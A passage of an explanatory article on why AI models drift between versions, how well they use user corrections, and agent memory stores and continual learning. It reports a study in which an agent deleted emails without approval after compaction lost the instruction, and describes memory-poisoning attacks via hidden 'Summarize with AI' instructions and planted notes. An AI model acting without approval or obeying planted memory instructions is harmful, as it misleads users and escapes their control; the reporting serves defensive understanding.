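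Another, weaker argument is that all three changes saved Anthropic money and so were unlikely to be accidents. arknill concedes that this can't prove intent. Anthropic had openly described the effort and length changes as ways to reduce delays or output, which also reduces computing. The bug may even have raised costs, since it made the system process text that it would otherwise have taken from the cache.

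### What a dated version fixes

Developers could keep using the launch version of GPT-4o by calling the dated version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, through OpenAI's API while ChatGPT's version changed. The name chatgpt-4o-latest switched to newer weights as OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT. Lambert wished OpenAI had given the flattering version an official identifier so that people could refer to it exactly.

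The presence or absence of a date in a model's name does not reliably show whether the version is fixed. For models before the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic accepts short names that point to the latest dated version, but from that generation on, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 permanently refers to one version. In a Hacker News discussion among arnaudsm and other developers, one commenter quoted Google's notice that the 03-25 version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview now pointed to the 05-06 version. The commenter considered the newer version slightly worse on most benchmarks and would have liked the option to keep the old one.

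Even a name that stays fixed covers only part of what determines an answer.

| What changed | Example | Would a fixed model version have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes |
| Effort | Claude Code, March 2026 | No, but developers who call the model directly can set the effort themselves |
| Session history | Claude Code, March 2026 | No, but their own software decides which history to send |
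| System prompt | Claude Code, April 2026 | No, but they write their own |
| Routing and choice of tokens | Claude, August and September 2025 | No, and they cannot control these |

The last row refers to the infrastructure bugs of 2025, which did affect developers who called Claude directly. One of these bugs arose from an attempted fix. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, so users could get the wrong word even when the weights assigned the right probabilities.

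The quality of the same version also depended on where a customer used it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the bug that sent Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers never affected more than 0.18% of them, far below the overall peak. The bug affected some people repeatedly, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

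Users can sometimes freeze the harness as well. arknill turned off automatic updates and stayed on Claude Code 2.1.109, which avoided the word limit introduced in version 2.1.111. But by arknill's own dating, this version still had the lower default effort, which was not fixed until version 2.1.117. Anyone who freezes software keeps its existing faults and has to decide when a repair is worth the risk of an update. arknill wants developers of AI coding tools to offer a long-term support channel instead, with at least twelve months on the same model, a record of every change to the system prompt and a supported way to return to an earlier version.

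Researchers have asked for something similar in *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum requesting a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that published results can be reproduced. They don't mind if OpenAI keeps the built-in system prompt secret, as long as the prompt does not change.

Such a version would still not last indefinitely. OpenAI normally gives at least three months' notice before retiring specialised variants, including chat models, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It shut down gpt-5-chat-latest in July 2026 and set 23 October as the shutdown date for gpt-4o-2024-05-13. A customer who moves to a newer model and finds it worse can return to the old one only while the developer still serves it, even if the developer keeps the weights after that.

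## Corrections given during a conversation

Users of GPT-4o and Claude Code had to wait for the developers to make repairs. But anyone who gets a wrong answer can also type a correction and ask again within seconds. The outcome depends on how well the model uses the correction c, or, in the earlier notation, how close π_θ(y* | x, c) comes to 1. On hard problems, this probability can stay well below 1 even when the feedback is excellent. Some of the most common ways of correcting a chatbot are also among the least effective.

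### Near-ideal feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models better feedback than most users could. One model, the solver, attempted a problem. If it failed, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a worked solution. Software masked the final answer in its feedback so the solver could not copy it. The solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

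Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. This ceiling allows for any poor feedback. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25% below the ceiling. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap was eight problems at most. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8%.

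Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The researchers used o4-mini to classify the errors that the two Claude versions still made on four of the tasks. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

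The cause of this resistance to feedback remains unknown. Solvers that gave their first answer a high probability were no more resistant than others, resistance was no worse on familiar topics than on obscure ones, and different models got stuck on different questions. Having the solver generate 25 answers and discard any it had already tried improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling.

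These solvers had a harder job than the model in the tax example, where the accountant supplies the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) tests that easier case on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 81 trivia questions it had answered wrongly twice. Asking again had corrected three of the answers by the tenth turn. Giving the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95% of them, depending on the wording, which still left 4 to 20 wrong. Hedged messages worked about as well as confident ones.

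### Feedback from real users

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked how much a user's complaint adds to a plain request for a better answer. From a public collection of real conversations, they took 1,000 cases in which a user objected to a chatbot's answer. They kept only objections that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded, for example, a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan. A model revised each answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision dealt with the problem. They also took 500 good answers and had a model write four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error, and feedback on those versions.

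| Answers | Revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B (small) | 42.7% | 77.9% |

This is compatible with the plateau that Jiang and colleagues found, because feedback can help a lot without the model using all of it. They measured the distance to a ceiling, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the improvement over having no feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the real complaints without reading them, so when a user's correction seems to work, the improvement may often come from the second attempt. Qwen3-8B found fewer errors by itself and gained more from having them pointed out.

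The gain in real conversations is probably genuine, since the planted errors show the same pattern, but its size is uncertain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge on those conversations. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real conversations.

Automatic judges can also miss the gain. The researchers took the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which of the two revisions was better overall. It preferred the revision made with feedback in just 34% of the comparisons between Gemini 3 Flash's revisions. A developer who relied on such comparisons, for example when training a model on users' follow-up messages, could easily conclude that users' corrections are worthless.

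### Revisions that miss the point or break something else

Benchmarks often report Pass@K, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts. Each attempt comes from the same distribution, π_θ(y | x). Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, instead let the model see its earlier attempts y and the feedback f on each, so that attempt t comes from

π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, f_1, …, y_(t−1), f_(t−1))

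Seq@K is the share of tasks solved within K such attempts. Both measures use the same weights, so a difference between the two scores comes from how the model uses the added text.

Feedback can help much more than extra independent attempts. On tasks that require specialist knowledge, independent attempts solved at most about 14%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of these tasks at the first attempt but half of them within five attempts when it received feedback. The model wrote this feedback itself, with the grading criteria in view. Skill at using feedback also seems to be separate from skill at repeated guessing. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gains from feedback and from extra independent attempts were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

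Yet many revisions did not follow the feedback. The researchers found 14 unhelpful revisions by hand, used them to write instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, and had it examine 842 revisions. It judged that 22% met none of the requests in the feedback, 34% met some and 44% met all. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In every later attempt, the model repeated its argument about painting and just recommended a different side job.

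Revisions that made every requested change often still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened more often in tasks with many requirements than in coding tasks. Retraining carries the same risk, but in a conversation the user has to check for new faults, and a user who checks only the part they complained about will miss them.

The content of the feedback matters as much as the model that receives it. On the specialist tasks, models repaired 36.8% of the failed requirements with feedback from critics that could not see the grading criteria, about the same as the 36.5% they repaired by starting again with no feedback. Critics that could see the criteria raised this to 73.8%. In coding, where a model can often work out why a program failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 to 26 points just from being told that its program had failed.

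A revision may also follow the correction on the surface while keeping the structure of the old answer. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests for writing, plans and code, then clarified what the user meant. In coding, the models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of cases but changed their work to match it in 86.4%. An early assumption is harder to remove from a program because other parts come to depend on it. In a small test, telling the model to discard its assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. This is worth trying, although most attempts still failed.

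### When a record of failure makes repetition likelier

An agent works by writing calls to tools, such as a calendar or a file system. When a call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will try something else. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption on six small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, mostly in a simulated office with twelve tools.

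Let C be the context before the attempt, a the call that fails and o the error message. The quantity of interest is the change in the log-probability of writing a again:

log π_θ(a | C, a, o) − log π_θ(a | C)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies a probability by e (about 2.72). A token's probability would rise from 0.10 to about 0.27, for example. If the model learned from the failure, the change would be negative. It was positive for all six models and averaged 1.03 nats per token, a factor of about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

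To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The failed call remained in the context with no indication that it had failed, and this accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, and here that tendency outweighed any effect of the error message. Changing the message's length made almost no difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a brief description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

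Asked for a creature beginning with "g", GPT-5.4 named a goblin only when the Codex prompt banned the word. The same tendency might explain this, though the result could also be chance.

Deleting the failed call altogether led to more repeated failures. When Gumaan let one model with half a billion weights work freely on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure with the standard record, and 80% did with the failed step deleted. The test always took the most probable token, so restoring the earlier context also restored the earlier mistake. A user who pastes the same question into a new conversation runs a similar risk. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so they have more chance of giving a different answer. But when *Not One Belief* put the original questions to Qwen2.5-7B in fresh chats, none of the 81 wrong answers became right.

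Within each family of models, the larger ones showed a milder effect. Gumaan's trend line reaches zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out a single model can shift that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Results for larger commercial models vary. Yen and colleagues found that Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

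### How people correct chatbots, and why they stop

A model or a researcher wrote the feedback in most of these experiments. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven were experienced users at technology companies and universities, and five used chatbots mainly for simple questions.

Participants often began by repeating or rephrasing the request. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one explained. Some broke the task into smaller steps or added detail. If that didn't work, they started a new conversation, switched to another company's model or finished the job by hand. Repeating and restarting barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, because they give the model almost no new information.

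The researchers group people's reasons for giving up into four barriers. The model drifts from the goal, and bringing it back takes too long. Checking whether a correction has worked is tiring, especially when the model invents sources. Many users know that an answer is wrong but can't explain why, and many give too little detail for the model to act on. One user would stop giving feedback if the model got basic things wrong more than twice. Some of the less experienced users hadn't realised that they could correct a chatbot.

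Such habits would help explain why corrections are rare. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". The interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, but they suggest that models look better when tested with laboratory feedback than they would with feedback from ordinary users. The researchers also built an interface designed to lower the four barriers. In a trial, 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than they did in ChatGPT.

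### Losing a correction as the conversation grows

A model that has accepted a correction may later stop following it, even though the correction is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares instructions to do something with instructions not to. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 followed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but still followed positive instructions 100% of the time. A likely reason is that each answer that follows a positive instruction shows the requested behavior and so serves as an example for the next answer. An accountant might therefore do better to type "use 800 euros" than "don't use 500".

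A model that breaks a rule may still be able to state it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, continued the conversation for up to 12 turns, and then tested separately whether each model could restate the rule and whether it followed it. In 88.6% of the failures, the model restated the rule correctly. The benchmark is small, and more than half of the failures came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the proportion was similar without it (84.4%). So asking a chatbot whether it remembers a correction is a poor test of whether it will apply the correction.

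Renewing an instruction seems to help for a while. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that compliance returned to its initial level whenever the user replaced the requirements with new ones, then fell again, often faster than before.

The harness can also remove the correction. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, many products replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed standing instructions in long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. They also asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for approval before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when told only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the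 summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

A simple change to the software prevented most of this loss. A separate program collected the user's standing instructions and attached them to the summary, and more than 90% of the instructions survived. Repeating the instruction by hand after compaction worked less well in the email test, where the agent still deleted messages in 13 sessions.

### Which failures stronger models reduce

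A correction can fail because the model doesn't use it, because the model loses track of it in a long conversation, or because the conversation ends. Better models help most with the first problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned single questions into conversations in which a simulated user changed their mind. When the user revised two details and did nothing else, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on school mathematics, compared with 99% when it received the whole question at once. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. But Jiang and colleagues show that a correction is harder to use when it describes the error without giving the answer, and that the model's ability to solve the problem then also limits how much feedback can help.

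Using a stronger model is a less dependable way to keep a correction from being lost in a long conversation. When the simulated user also added details and switched tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell to 80.5%, close to the older GPT-5.1's 82%. In Zhu and Yuan's test, DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash followed every rule, but its larger V4 Pro did not. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that scaling alone cannot solve the problem, because the model has to infer what the user meant from incomplete messages. Training aimed at the problem can help even small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights to answer as if they had received all the information in one message, which brought them to 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Such training cannot help if the harness has deleted the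 correction before the model reads the context.

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs fewer corrections. But while its weights are frozen, it still starts each new conversation without the corrections from earlier ones, unless someone has stored them as notes.

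## Written memory: a banking agent that learns with frozen weights

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much an agent with frozen weights can learn from its own notes. Their agent handles customers' requests at a simulated bank. After each conversation, it finds out whether it got the case right and writes a rule, which it can read in later conversations.

In the earlier notation, let M be the memory store and r(x, M) the notes that the agent finds there for request x. Its answers then come from

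π_θ(y | x, r(x, M))

Learning changes M and never θ.

### Turning feedback into a rule

During a conversation, the agent can search its notes but can't add to them, because the software discards anything it tries to save. This prevents the agent from storing a mistake it is confident about before anyone has checked the result. After the conversation, the software gives the agent the outcome and prompts it to write one rule in when-then form; further lessons are optional. An invented example of a rule is "WHEN a customer reports a lost card and refuses to wait for the post, THEN order a replacement with delivery set to courier."

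After a success, the agent records the action that solved the case. If it fails and receives a correction, it must copy the right actions word for word from the solution, and the software rejects its rule if an important value is missing. If the agent knows only that it failed, it can record what to avoid but is not allowed to guess the right answer.

The notes go into Spark, a memory system made by The Memory Company, where the paper's authors work. Spark screens out malicious or worthless notes, merges duplicates and ranks the rest partly by how useful agents found them. No person reviewed the notes in the experiment. A reminder at the start of each conversation tells the agent to search its notes before it replies, and to reread any relevant rule before taking an important action.

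### Ninety-seven tasks, four times each

The tasks come from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer. GPT-5.2 played the customer, following a persona and a goal that the agent could not see. The agent must find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if it leaves the bank's database in the right state. In earlier published results, leading models solved about 25% of these tasks in a single attempt, and only about 40% even with the crucial documents in the prompt.

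Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing the full set before repeating any task. The baseline agent searched the policy documents but kept no notes. A second agent kept notes and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. A third also kept notes, and after each failure it was shown the correct sequence of actions as well. All three could search the documents, so the notes should account for any improvement over the baseline.

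Tablan and colleagues ran all three versions on Mistral Large, a model whose weights are public. They repeated the baseline and correction versions on Claude Sonnet 5, but left out the verdict-only version because of its cost. Each model also read the notes the other had written from corrections, without adding to them.

| Model | Notes | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
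| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's, from corrections | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's, from corrections | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

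Verdicts raised Mistral Large's success per attempt to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The effect of verdicts may be small, since the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.7 to 15.7 for corrections. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without notes, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts.

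### How reliably the agent used its rules

Solving a task once is a generous standard, since Mistral solved seven of those 22 tasks once and then failed them in every later round. After solving a task using corrections, Mistral solved it again in the next round 65% of the time. The baseline agent, which had no notes, did so 61% of the time, because some tasks are easier than others. Claude Sonnet 5 used its notes more dependably, repeating its successes 83% of the time compared with 70% for its baseline. With verdicts, Mistral's rate was 88%, but 11 of the 16 tasks it solved were ones it could already solve without notes.

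The benchmark's own measure of reliability, pass^k, estimates the chance that an agent solves a task in every one of k attempts. A task that the agent solved in c of its four attempts contributes

C(c, k) / C(4, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose the agent fails at first, receives a correction and then succeeds three times. The task contributes 3/4 when k is 1, 3/6 when k is 2, 1/4 when k is 3 and nothing when k is 4. For k = 4, all three versions of Mistral scored the same 3.1%. Tablan and colleagues point out that this measure cannot reward an agent that has to fail before it can learn. But Mistral followed the ideal pattern of one failure and three successes on only four of the 22 newly solved tasks, so it probably also missed or misapplied some of its rules.

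### Learning or looking up answers

Since each task comes up four times, the agent may simply be storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that a rule describes a type of situation, that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that a model can use rules written by another model. The agent must recognise the situation before it can apply a rule, but the "then" half of a rule written from a correction is the answer, copied exactly from the benchmark's solution.

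In the first round of attempts, the agent did about as well as the baseline on tasks it had never seen, even though its store held lessons from most of the other tasks by the time it reached the last ones. It should have done better if those lessons had taught it much about banking in general. Tablan and colleagues suggest that it did no better because each task depends on its own decisive rule, and they acknowledge that they did not test the agent on new types of task. The experiment therefore shows that notes help when a case recurs, which may be enough for a bank that handles the same few hundred problems every week.

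Each model also did better with the other's notes, but much of what the notes passed on was the benchmark's correct solutions. Mistral's success rate per attempt rose by 22.4 percentage points with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's, although Mistral is much weaker. Whenever either model failed a task while building its notes, the software showed it the correct actions and required it to copy them. Sonnet's notes can therefore contain solutions to tasks that Sonnet could not solve itself. For example, Mistral solved one task in three of four attempts with Sonnet's notes, although neither model solved it in any other run.

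Tablan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gains mainly to how many tasks each model could solve. The quality of the notes may also matter. Both models had access to the same solutions, but Sonnet gained 14.9 points from its own notes and less than half as much from Mistral's, even though those were complete from the start. Sonnet's gain from Mistral's notes still shows that one model can use another's, so a company can keep its written corrections when it changes models.

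### If the feedback is wrong

Every verdict and correction in the experiment was accurate. In a real bank, a customer may say a problem is solved when it isn't, and a supervisor may type the wrong figure. Tablan and colleagues leave such errors to other parts of Spark, which they did not test here.

Some features that protect good rules would also protect bad ones. The agent is instructed never to contradict or weaken a note marked as a verified rule, and never to mark one down for being too strict. If a supervisor in the tax example entered 8,000 euros instead of 800, the agent would store 8,000 as verified. If a later conversation exposed the mistake, the agent could only add a separate note describing the conflict, which Spark's automatic curation or a person would then have to resolve. A correct rule would be just as hard to replace once the bank's policy changed.

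The authors' company also has an interest in showing that Spark works. The experiment compares Spark only with having no notes, not with a rival system or a plain text file, so it can't show that Spark in particular is needed. Each version ran only once. But the authors have released their software, prompts and results, so outsiders can see, for example, which rules the agent had to copy.

### How notes decay

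The banking experiment lasted only four rounds, and a store in daily use has far longer to go wrong. Tablan and colleagues cite *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about 37 times shorter. The model then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 12. In a test using decisions about a software project, only 46% of the decisions remained after three rounds of summarising, but the model carried on working as if nothing were missing. The figures depend heavily on the set-up. In another of the paper's tests, Sonnet 4.5 answered only 25% of questions after twofold compression. Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate record, which is closer to what Spark does with its rules.

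Keeping every record causes a different problem. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, a system that kept the full text of every session lost nothing, but the agent answered 54% of questions about changed facts with an out-of-date value. With a system that repeatedly rewrote its records to fit a fixed size, the agent gave out-of-date answers only 4% of the time, but the system lost 97% of the test facts. An accountant using the first system might get the old 500-euro limit because both limits are on file. With the second, the 800-euro limit might survive while the filing deadline disappears. None of the ten systems did best on every measure.

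Repeated rewriting can turn good notes into harmful ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without notes, and had it turn them into general lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all of them, but when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round. The model had merged puzzles that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

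Stronger models showed the same decline, though often from a higher peak. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of a larger set of puzzles without notes. With notes that it managed itself, it reached 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. In another comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it rewrote its notes in place, 64.0% when it could only add and delete notes, and 76.6% when it kept the original records. A when-then rule that copies exact values avoids some of this damage. But Spark also derives new notes from groups of related ones, and four rounds are too few to show how those notes perform over time.

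### Anthropic's memory and dreaming

In April 2026 Anthropic added memory stores to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on a ready-made harness. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer, Rakuten, as saying its agents made 97% fewer errors on their first attempt, but does not describe how Rakuten measured this.

A store is a folder of text files. The agent reads and writes them with the same tools it uses for other files, and its system prompt includes the folder's location. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, developers can also read, edit and delete the files directly. Nobody can correct a model's weights line by line like this. A developer who changes the 500-euro limit to 800 in a shared store only has to do it once, because every agent that reads the store in later sessions will find the new figure.

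Each change creates a saved version, so developers can see which session wrote a note and restore an earlier version. They can also erase the content of an old version, for example if it contains a password, while keeping the record of who changed it and when.

Anthropic announced "dreaming" on 6 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Agents normally write notes one session at a time, so a store gradually fills with duplicates and contradictions. A dream is a separate job in which a Claude model reads one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted notes with the latest value, and adds patterns found across sessions. For instance, if several agents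 had each struggled with the same type of file, the new store might contain a general instruction for handling it.

The dream leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new one and either use it or delete it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can review changes first or let dreaming update memory automatically. Since each dream produces a separate store, automatic updating presumably means that software switches the agents to the new store without anyone checking it. Review can be laborious, because a store can hold 10,000 notes and a dream may reorganise all of them.

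Dreaming avoids part of the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because the model can reread the original transcripts instead of relying only on earlier summaries. This helps less if each dream starts from the previous dream's output and sees only recent sessions. Preferring the latest value works for a tax limit that has changed, but gives the wrong result if the latest value is a mistake. The legal software company Harvey saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming, though Anthropic gives no further details. Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

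### How a bad note spreads

If an agent saves a user's lie in a shared store, every other agent that reads the store may act on it. By default, Anthropic lets a session read and write to the stores attached to it. A developer can make a store read-only, and the file system then blocks any attempt by the agent to write to it. Anthropic suggests read-only stores for reference material that many sessions share, and separate stores for notes about individual users.

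A store can fill with errors even if nobody attacks it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly looked up a few records, answered a question from them and saved its answer as a new record. No record was deliberately false, yet 99% of the store ended up false. Once wrong records are common, the agent is more likely to find and copy them, and the repeated errors then look like agreement. Writing rules only after outside feedback, as the banking agent did, should make this much less likely.

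Outsiders are already trying to plant notes in assistants' memory. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry hidden instructions for a visitor's assistant, such as to remember a particular firm as a trusted source. An assistant that obeyed could keep recommending the firm long after the user had forgotten the page. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These were attempts, and Microsoft has added defences to its own assistant, Copilot.

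Agents often trust their notes too readily. *AgentCanary* (2026) planted harmful notes in agents' memory, tested the agents on ordinary tasks, and found that most of them seldom examined stored notes as carefully as new information from outside. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the others. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends recording where a note came from before saving it, and checking it for relevance and tampering each time an agent retrieves it. It also advises controlling access with ordinary software rather than instructions to the model.

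Deleting a bad note may not remove all its effects. An agent may have already used it to write other notes, or a dream may have merged it into a more general one. A later dream could also restore it from the transcript of a session in which an agent relied on it. *MemSecBench* (2026) also lists the opposite error, where a repair removes good notes along with the malicious ones. Saved versions help developers trace the damage, but Anthropic may delete older ones after 30 days. A company that discovers a planted note after two months might need its own exported copies to see what the store contained before.

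## When lasting learning requires changing the weights

Each of the banking agent's rules fit in a sentence, but much of what people learn at work is harder to write down, such as how to tell a serious client complaint from a routine one. In the earlier notation, a developer can leave the weights θ unchanged as long as some text c makes π_θ(y* | x, c) high enough. If nobody can write such a text for a lesson, the model needs new weights to learn it.

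### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means learning during use, and retaining what is learned, without losing earlier abilities. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, considers its absence a major limit on current models. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that large companies make little use of language models because it is hard to get ordinary human work out of them, not because managers are stodgy. He reached this view after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his podcast.

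Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They train models in advance to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, in which case human-level AI isn't close. But the training could be worthwhile even if each copy of a model could learn Excel alone, because it makes the skill available to every user at once.

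Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem is serious, according to Transformer. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is a somewhat different complaint, because a model that generalises badly would gain little from each lesson even if it could keep them all.

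Nathan Lambert argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He thinks companies can keep scaling up their systems until the result looks just like human learning. People seem to have hardly tried the alternative to changing the weights, which is to give a model the context it needs. Lambert knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. He hadn't tried it with his newsletter, Interconnects, either, although GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything published there came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing model's context.

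Zhu and Yuan found that models often broke rules they could still restate, so fitting a text into the context doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. A comment on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* compares a model reading its context to someone choosing among a fixed set of hypotheses, who can use more evidence to choose better but can't reach the right hypothesis if it isn't in the set. A fixed set might make it hard for a model to learn an unfamiliar science, though not a new tax limit. Lambert could reply that larger models start with a larger set.

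In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", though the remark as quoted by Transformer doesn't describe that evidence. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Anthropic released memory stores and dreaming in spring 2026. Both leave the weights unchanged, so the company's public answer so far is closer to Lambert's position than to Patel's. Since these statements, developers have released much stronger models that don't learn during use, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This supports Lambert's view of the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that such a model could learn a whole job from notes.

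### Text and training on the same tests

Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere tested both approaches in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They distinguish change in "space", where a model meets a new domain and has to keep its old skills, from change in "time", where the task stays the same but the facts it depends on change. For an accountant, taking on payroll work is a change in space, and a new write-off limit is a change in time.

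Researchers applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They introduced material in stages, and most of the methods carried what was learned in one stage into the next.

| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt | Rewrites the prompt after reviewing attempts and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | A playbook of written advice | Adds, keeps or drops entries |
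| SFT | All the weights | Fine-tunes on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights | Fine-tunes while pulling the model towards its own previous version |
| GRPO | All the weights | Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question |
| SDPO | All the weights | Trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
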